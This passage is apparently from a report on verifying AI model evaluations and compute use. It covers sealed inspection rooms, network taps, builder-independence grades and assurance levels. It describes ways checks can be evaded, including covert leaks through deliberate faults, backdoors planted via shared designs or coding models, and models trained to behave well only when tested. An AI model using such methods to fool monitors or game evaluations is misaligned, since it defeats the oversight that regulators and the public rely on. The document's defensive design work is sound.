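Opening five devices protects against a rigged measurement as well as opening nine does, but the host is much less likely to be caught. If the inspector opens only five, there is a 40 per cent chance that the altered device is neither used nor opened, in which case the host may try again.

The figures depend on the inspector recognising an altered device on opening it, and on nobody replacing the chosen device before it is measured. Tipton's swap happened after the review, so an inspector has to watch or seal the device from the moment it is chosen.

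Random selection cannot reveal a backdoor in the shared design. If one party slipped it into the plans that both approved, all ten devices will contain it and match the plans, so the inspector will find no difference no matter how many he opens. The same is true if a chip factory altered every chip in the batch. Only someone who studies the design itself, or compares the chips with ones from elsewhere, has a chance of noticing.

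Hashes already show whether two copies of an AI evaluation tool's software are the same, so random selection is most useful for servers, chips and storage drives. Opening a modern chip usually destroys it, and nine servers full of graphics chips are expensive. The parties can reduce the cost by randomly selecting individual components, such as memory units, instead of whole machines.

### A design with no mutually trusted chip

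Even opening a chip may not reveal sabotage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build a complex chip that two rival states could both trust. For the same reason, Cankaya's design does not depend on attested execution, which requires trust in a chip maker.

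Cankaya wants to let states check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, for example a rule that companies may run only models that have passed an agreed set of evaluations. The design separates collecting evidence from judging it. Evidence collection runs all the time:

1. A device called a network tap copies everything that enters or leaves a group of the host's servers. The tap computes hashes of this traffic and sends out nothing else. Nobody can reprogram it.
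2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to both sides. The host computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly.

The inspector can later ask about any of those hashes:

4. The inspector picks some at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off room inside its own data centre.
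5. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, from different supply chains. The host trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes and runs the model's calculation again.
6. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and both sides receive it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Since all three must agree, no party can forge a result alone, though any of them can block one. Both sides need to trust only simple parts with no computing power, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and the walls of the room. A splitter is just two glass fibres melted together, so they can examine it under a microscope.

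Each side also needs its own trusted computer, which can be very small. This computer gives the heavy work to a fast commercial chip that nobody trusts, but withholds the answer the host claims to have got, so that a rigged chip can't simply repeat it. The small computer then compares the chip's answer with the host's, which is not much harder than counting ratings on an Apple IIe.

This design could expose a developer who secretly sends the requests to a safer model, which a relay between the tool and the model cannot do. In the worked example, the inspector could pick 100 of the 1,000 replies and have all three groups of computers regenerate them with the declared model. If 41 of the replies had come from another model, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, as with re-scoring.

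The repeated calculation has to match the original to the last bit. Cankaya prefers to let the host work normally and record details such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests it processed together, rather than slow the original run with something like RepOps. The computers in the sealed room can use these details to add numbers in the same order as the original run. This makes the checking slower, but only for the sample.

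### Leaks, false alarms and shared programs

The inspector's computers in the sealed room handle the host's secrets, so they must not be able to send messages out. They could do so by varying the timing or brightness of their light signals. In Cankaya's design, the host's equipment therefore receives each signal and retransmits it, and the inspector gets a copy to check that the host hasn't changed it.

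A rigged computer could also send a message by giving a wrong answer on purpose, since the inspector would notice that no result came out. Cankaya puts this leak at one bit per fault and suggests that the parties agree on a limit. But the inspector also learns which checks failed. Ten faults in 1,000 checks can occur in about 2⁷⁸ patterns, enough to carry about 78 bits. That is negligible compared with a model's weights but more than half of a 128-bit encryption key, so the limit should be low and no keys should enter the room.

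The design relies on deterrence more than on perfect security. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, and cites a principle from Aumann and Lindell that such a party won't cheat if the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. In the example where nine of ten devices are opened, a state that alters one device has a 90 per cent chance of being caught and a 10 per cent chance of success. It would expect to benefit only if the gain from success were more than nine times the harm from exposure.

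That calculation fails if a state can explain away being caught. A mismatch could come from a software bug or a cosmic ray as well as from cheating, and Huawei's messy builds showed how a large number of innocent mismatches can hide one caused by cheating. If the inspector treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on steps for investigating a fault, but the draft does not specify those steps.

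As with refereed delegation, a backdoor in a program that everyone has approved would go undetected, because all three groups of computers would produce the same false rating. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors in AI systems as an open problem. The parties therefore still have to inspect the tool itself and have people from both sides re-score some of the answers.

### One shared data centre or a room in each

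Rivals could evaluate models in one data centre that both have verified, instead of adding checks to each existing data centre. They could watch its construction, choose its hardware at random and guard it together. One building is easier to protect than many, and each additional sealed room is another place where secrets could escape. But developers would have to send their models there, whereas if each data centre had its own sealed room, not even encrypted data would have to leave. Cankaya describes both options for the sealed room and sees keeping sensitive data on site as an advantage.

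Delegates at a 2011 British-Norwegian workshop discussed a similar choice for warheads. They thought a dedicated building might help, because the existing ones weren't designed for inspections and visits would disrupt ordinary work there. However, a dedicated building might cost too much, and many of the technical problems would remain.

A shared centre seems the better choice for evaluations if the parties test only a few models before release, since it could be small. But it could not show which models a country was running elsewhere. Checking that would require taps in the ordinary data centres. Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya hopes to keep the taps' cost below 10 per cent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally below 1 per cent.

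### What exists in late 2026

Cankaya's draft, which cites work from as recently as June 2026, describes many parts that exist separately:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, in use at stock exchanges and telephone companies | A tap whose hashes several distrusting parties check, tested against attack |
| Filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
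| Exact repetition of a model's calculation | A demonstration with a model of four billion parameters | Software fast enough for routine use |
| A small device that checks a computer's output before release | A prototype that relies on one trusted device | A version in which several parties check one another |
| The sealed room and the complete system | A design on paper | A prototype, and attempts to break it |

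Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, because the inspector's computers would no longer need to handle the host's data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 28 chips could produce 3,000. If cheating occurred in 0.1 per cent of cases, 3,000 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The parties would still have to allow for small rounding differences.

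Several basic questions are still open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them without creating another path for leaks. The nuclear work suggests that such details can take decades to work out. AI researchers have some advantages, since they can copy software freely and test it on real models, whereas Kütt and Glaser had to use cobalt and caesium in place of a warhead.

Political support is also uncertain. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither government appears to have said publicly that the dialogue will cover verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues report that Western and Chinese academics in unofficial talks had already identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. They also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War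 on ways to verify nuclear agreements. That work helped the two countries make progress on arms control, so rivals can start building and attacking a shared prototype before they have a treaty.

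## What must be assumed about the builders, and how to grade the result

Every check described so far depends on somebody's honesty or skill. A rebuild from source depends on whoever read the source, a comparison of two tools depends on their builders not having colluded, and an attestation depends on a chip maker. An auditor can test some of these assumptions but can only make others more plausible, so an audit report should list the ones it relies on.

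*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a company trained a model as agreed, assumes that the company cannot change its hashes after posting them or predict which parts of the training the checkers will pick. It also assumes that the company keeps the evidence and hands it over when asked. Most members of the checking committee are assumed to be honest, as is whoever calibrates the boundary that the checks use, and everyone is assumed to act in their own financial interest. Because the paper lists these assumptions, a reader who doubts one can see where the scheme might fail.

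### Six assumptions about builders

Many schemes assume that at least one builder is honest. No test can prove this, because a dishonest builder can behave well whenever it expects a check. Disguised known-answer tests can only prove dishonesty. If all the builders are dishonest and want the model to pass, every tool in the worked example will report 19 harmful answers, and the auditor will find the other 41 only by having outsiders re-score the answers.

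An auditor who relies on rivalry between builders instead of their honesty must assume that the rivals do not collude, because matching verdicts from five colluding builders are no more evidence than a verdict from one. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest testing this assumption by mapping who pays, hosts and can instruct each party. Outsiders can check the map against contracts and payment records, but it won't show a secret payment. Brundage and colleagues want rewards for whistleblowers who disclose theft or unreported use of computing power, and a similar reward could encourage people to report secret payments.

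The builders' interests must also conflict in the particular audit. Before each audit, the auditor can write down what every builder gains if the model passes and if it fails. A competitor that rents data centres to the developer may want a pass too. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment that doesn't depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. In other industries, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. The same test suits a firm that sells evaluation tools, but the limit may have to be higher because there are so few leading AI companies. If two builders want the same verdict, the auditor should treat their tools as a single tool.

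An honest builder or reviewer also has to be competent enough to notice a fault, because an incompetent reviewer's failure to report one is no evidence that the tool has none. The auditor can measure competence by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds, but should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything finds every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite the verification company Certisyn, which ran its instrument on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an instrument with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5 per cent would still have one chance in 20 of raising none in 60 clean cases.

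Builders must commit to their work before anyone chooses the checks, or they can confine their cheating to places nobody will check. This assumption is the easiest to test, because the date of a published hash shows whether it came before the checks were chosen at random. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) builds this order into a zero-knowledge proof. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the trainer proves how the committed model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. A trainer who knew the test before committing could swap in a weaker model and still pass.

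Finally, the builders must not share a supplier, or one attacker could corrupt all their tools. The parts lists they exchange should include chips and cloud companies as well as software packages. For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues want several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". Hardly any two AI evaluation tools would meet that standard if it were taken literally, because most use Python, Linux and Nvidia chips. A more realistic approach is to replace the shared parts that have substitutes and check the rest by a separate method, such as double-compiling a shared compiler. Cankaya's design uses small trusted computers to check the chips.

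The table shows which assumptions each scheme needs to work as promised. Few schemes need a separate assumption about collusion, because most already assume enough honest people to expose or outvote the conspirators.

| Scheme | Who must be honest | No collusion | Opposed interests | Competence | Commitment first | No shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from source | Whoever reads the source | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, for compilers |
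| Re-scoring a random sample | The re-scorers | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparing two rivals' tools | Whoever settles disputes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote among tools | Most builders | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refereed delegation | One party and the referee | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attested execution | The chip maker, and sometimes the cloud company | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
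| Zero-knowledge proof with a public setup | One participant in the setup | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *OVIG* | Most of the committee, and whoever calibrates the boundary | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

### Setup ceremonies

When a zero-knowledge proof system needs a secret setup, no single party can run it to everybody's satisfaction, because that party could keep the secret and forge proofs. Cryptographers therefore hold public ceremonies, in which many people create the secret number together and nobody ever learns it:

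1. The first participant picks a random number a and publishes a long list of values that encode its powers (a, a², a³ and so on). Other people can calculate with these values but cannot work out a. The participant then deletes a.
2. The second participant picks b and converts the list into one that encodes the powers of a × b, without knowing a. The participant publishes the new list and deletes b.
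3. Everyone else does the same in turn, and publishes evidence of having built on the previous list.
4. The final secret is the product of all the numbers.

The secret is safe if at least one participant picked a number at random and deleted it. A small example, using remainders after division by 11, shows why. Suppose two dishonest participants kept their numbers, 3 and 5, whose product leaves a remainder of 4. The third, honest participant's number could be anything from 1 to 10. Multiplying 4 by each of these gives ten different remainders, so the final secret could still be any number from 1 to 10, and the dishonest participants know no more about it than an outsider does. Real ceremonies use numbers with about 77 digits.

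The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 after a ceremony with six participants. In 2023, the Ethereum blockchain held one with more than 141,000 contributions, probably from fewer people, since one person could contribute more than once. Ethereum needed the ceremony for data storage rather than for auditing AI, but the secret is of the same kind. The exact number of people hardly matters, because a sceptic can take part and then has to trust only themselves.

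Adding participants helps much more when a scheme needs only one honest participant than when it needs an honest majority. The table assumes that each participant independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest.

| Participants | Chance that all are dishonest | Chance that most are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.3% |

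These figures assume that the participants are independent of one another. If there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone's software secretly keeps the numbers, adding participants cannot reduce the risk below 1 per cent. Participants should therefore use programs by different authors.

A ceremony also protects only the secret number. Even after a perfect ceremony, a bug in the proof software can make the proofs worthless. *Unfaithful claims*, by the security firm OtterSec, describes how the firm broke six systems meant to prove that a program ran correctly. Some proof systems don't need a secret number, and Scaramuzza and colleagues list this among five properties to look for when choosing one.

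An auditor can't directly copy the ceremony for evaluation tools. It is possible to prove mathematically that each participant followed the ceremony's rules, but not that a judge rated an answer correctly. Each additional tool also needs access to the test items and the model, whereas participants in a ceremony receive no secrets.

### Tools written by the same AI model

If rival firms write their evaluation tools with the same AI coding model, that model is a builder of both, so the tools may come largely from the same source despite having different human authors.

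The most likely result is that the tools share mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among programs helped least when one model had written all of them.

Somebody could also plant a backdoor deliberately by tampering with a popular coding model so that it adds the same flaw to every scoring program it writes, much as Thompson's compiler added code to every login program. People can read the source code that the coding model produces, while Thompson's additions appeared only in the executable. This advantage disappears if the reviewers ask the same model to check the code.

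The company that owns the coding model may even be the one under audit. If an auditor writes a tool with Anthropic's model Claude and then uses the tool to test Claude, Anthropic is both the model developer and a builder. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody at Anthropic knows about the audit, and the auditor can easily avoid it by writing the tool with another company's model.

To find out whether two tools share a coding model, the parties can ask each builder which model wrote which files. Coding programs often label their own changes, but a programmer can remove the label or paste the code in by hand, so the parties still have to trust the builder's answer. A more direct test is to plant the same faults in the inputs to both tools and see whether the tools miss the same ones.

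Banning AI-written code would be unrealistic, and for most of a tool it would bring little benefit. But the scoring code in the worked example is short and determines the verdict, so one party could write its version by hand while the other uses a coding model. Humans should also write the specification, because two tools that follow the same flawed specification will make the same mistake no matter who wrote their code.

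### A scale from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence on three separate questions, each from 0 to 3. Auditors usually describe themselves as either independent or not. The scale was designed for audits of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, but auditors can also apply it to the test of a single model.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI and the audited AI share? | How strong is the evidence? |
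|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, software and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Software, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud company | Signed records that an outsider has witnessed, which reveal later changes |
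| 3 | A regulator, insurer or similar body that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained part, and the auditor gets its data separately | Records made under attestation, which also reveal invented entries |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants a false verdict will attack the weakest point, so a strong score on one question can't make up for a poor score on another. A regulator that uses the developer's model as its judge and accepts the developer's account as evidence gets a 0, despite its legal powers. If a party won't disclose which components it uses, its score for shared components can't exceed 1.

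Grading an audit by its lowest score is cautious, but it can still be too generous. Ghanem and Al-Bander used assumed, not measured, numbers to estimate how well an audit with each of the 64 possible combinations of scores would detect the fault it was worst at finding. The lowest score overstated the audit's strength in 26.6 per cent of combinations, and the average of the three scores did so in 92.2 per cent. Even among audits with the same grade, detection varied widely. Those graded 1 would detect anywhere from none to 51.6 per cent of the faults they were worst at finding. An audit report should therefore give all three scores.

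None of the three scores measures how much an audit covered. Certisyn found that 74 of the web pages in its records were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, because that was where its program stopped reading. A signature on such a record would be valid even though the record may contain only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. In the worked example, this would reveal a tool that had scored only the first 900 answers.

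### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. They call the costs below very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor can find | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
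| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and selective reporting | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Rigged monitoring systems, collusion and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

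Auditors at AAL-3 assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A backdoored evaluation tool is much like a rigged monitoring system, so even AAL-3 could miss it. At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume that the monitoring works, and experts attack the verification methods and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

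### Grading the worked example

Suppose the developer hires the auditor, the outside firm won't name the model behind its judge, and the tool logs its results on the developer's computers. The table compares this arrangement with an improved one, in which the auditor uses another vendor's judge, runs the test in an attested enclave and has people score a sample of the answers.

| | Tool as delivered | After the improvements |
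|---|---|---|
| Control of the auditor | 2 | 2 |
| Shared components | 1 at most | 2 or 3 |
| Strength of evidence | 1 | 3 |
| Grade, from 0 to 3 | 1 at most | 2 |
| Assurance level, from 1 to 4 | AAL-1 | AAL-1 |

Better technology cannot raise the grade to 3 while the developer pays the auditor. It doesn't change the assurance level either, because an audit that examines one model for a few weeks reveals little about the rest of the company. To reach AAL-2, the auditor would need to spend months on the work, interview staff, read internal documents and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

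Neither scale grades the tool's builder. If the firm's scoring code drops 41 harmful ratings and nobody re-scores the answers, the improved test still gets a 2 and passes a model that should fail. The auditor can partly fill this gap by asking who controls and pays each builder, as well as who controls the auditor.

The scale also leaves out coding models. It covers only the parts in use during the test, so a simple rule-based check can get a 3 for shared components even if the tested model wrote it. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a similar problem, a mistake in the specification that both authors share, which a list of software components would not show. The auditor should add the coding model to the list of components.

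### The objection that verification creates false trust

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) questions the cryptographic and statistical methods that researchers have developed for verifying AI companies' claims. These methods have to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can check. The paper argues that this step relies on shared, unexamined assumptions, which lead to systematic fallacies in existing methods. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public may trust these developers more because of the verification.

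The worked example is open to this criticism. The public wants to know whether a model is safe, but the auditor can verify only that a judge rated fewer than 20 of 1,000 replies harmful. A developer could train its model to behave well on that kind of test and nowhere else, and every hash, attestation and proof would still be valid. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests, so even perfectly accurate test equipment could give results that didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

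The best reply is that a proof need not establish so much. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe their proofs as evidence about well-defined calculations, which an auditor then considers when deciding whether a company complies with the rules. On this view, the fault lies with anyone who presents such a proof as a proof of safety. A company that wants a proof must also state its claim precisely first. Without technical verification, outsiders would have only the companies' own statements, which are often too vague to check. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims that 12 model makers had published about their models, and found that only 21 per cent could be checked directly from the information released with them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

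This reply works for an auditor who reads the whole report, but not for a customer who sees the word "verified" on a website. Paris and colleagues want technical checks to work alongside non-technical ones, and both grading schemes partly do this. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews and unannounced inspections. Ghanem and Al-Bander require a named person, never an AI system, to sign the audit opinion, and let that person withhold it. Having to sign gives that person a reason to ask whether the verified claim is the one that matters.

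### What voids a finding

An audit finding can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count. For an evaluation tool, the auditor can apply a stricter rule, under which any change in a file's hash ends the finding for that file. The auditor then decides how much of the work to repeat.

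| What has changed | What is no longer valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's program | The inspection of its source code | Read the changes, rebuild the program and run the known-answer tests |
| An imported package | The inspection of that package | Compare the old and new source, then rebuild and test the whole tool |
| The judge model | Its measured error rate, and comparisons with earlier results | Run new known-answer tests and have people re-score a new sample |
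| The test items | The inspection of the items | Read the new items and publish a new hash |
| The model under test | The verdict, but not the inspection of the tool | Run the whole test again |
| Nothing, but someone has stolen a chip's signing key | Attestations that the thief could have forged | Run the test again on other hardware |
| Nothing, but a builder turns out to have cheated | All findings about that builder's parts | Replace the parts, or inspect them again with different reviewers |

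The auditor should run the known-answer tests on the complete tool after every update, because a change in one small package can affect the whole tool.

Version numbers and file sizes are poor substitutes for hashes. Certisyn found 298 web pages whose content had changed between visits, but 294 of them were still the same length. Even a matching hash can mislead if a program doesn't use everything in the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety package that was released with most of its rules silently switched off, and note that attesting the package would not by itself have caught this. An evaluation tool should therefore record what it loaded, including the number of test items, the threshold and the judge's instructions.

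If the judge runs on another company's servers, the auditor has no file to hash and may not hear about an update. The auditor can check for changes by submitting the same prepared answers before and after each audit and comparing the ratings. If a new version of the judge changes 5 per cent of its ratings, a set of 59 answers has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one change. This works only if an unchanged judge always gives the same answer the same rating, so the auditor has to check that first.

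People who relied on the old finding also need to know that it has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions and is updated after material changes. If the tracker also listed the evaluation tool's hashes, a customer could check whether a February certificate still applied to the tool in use in March.
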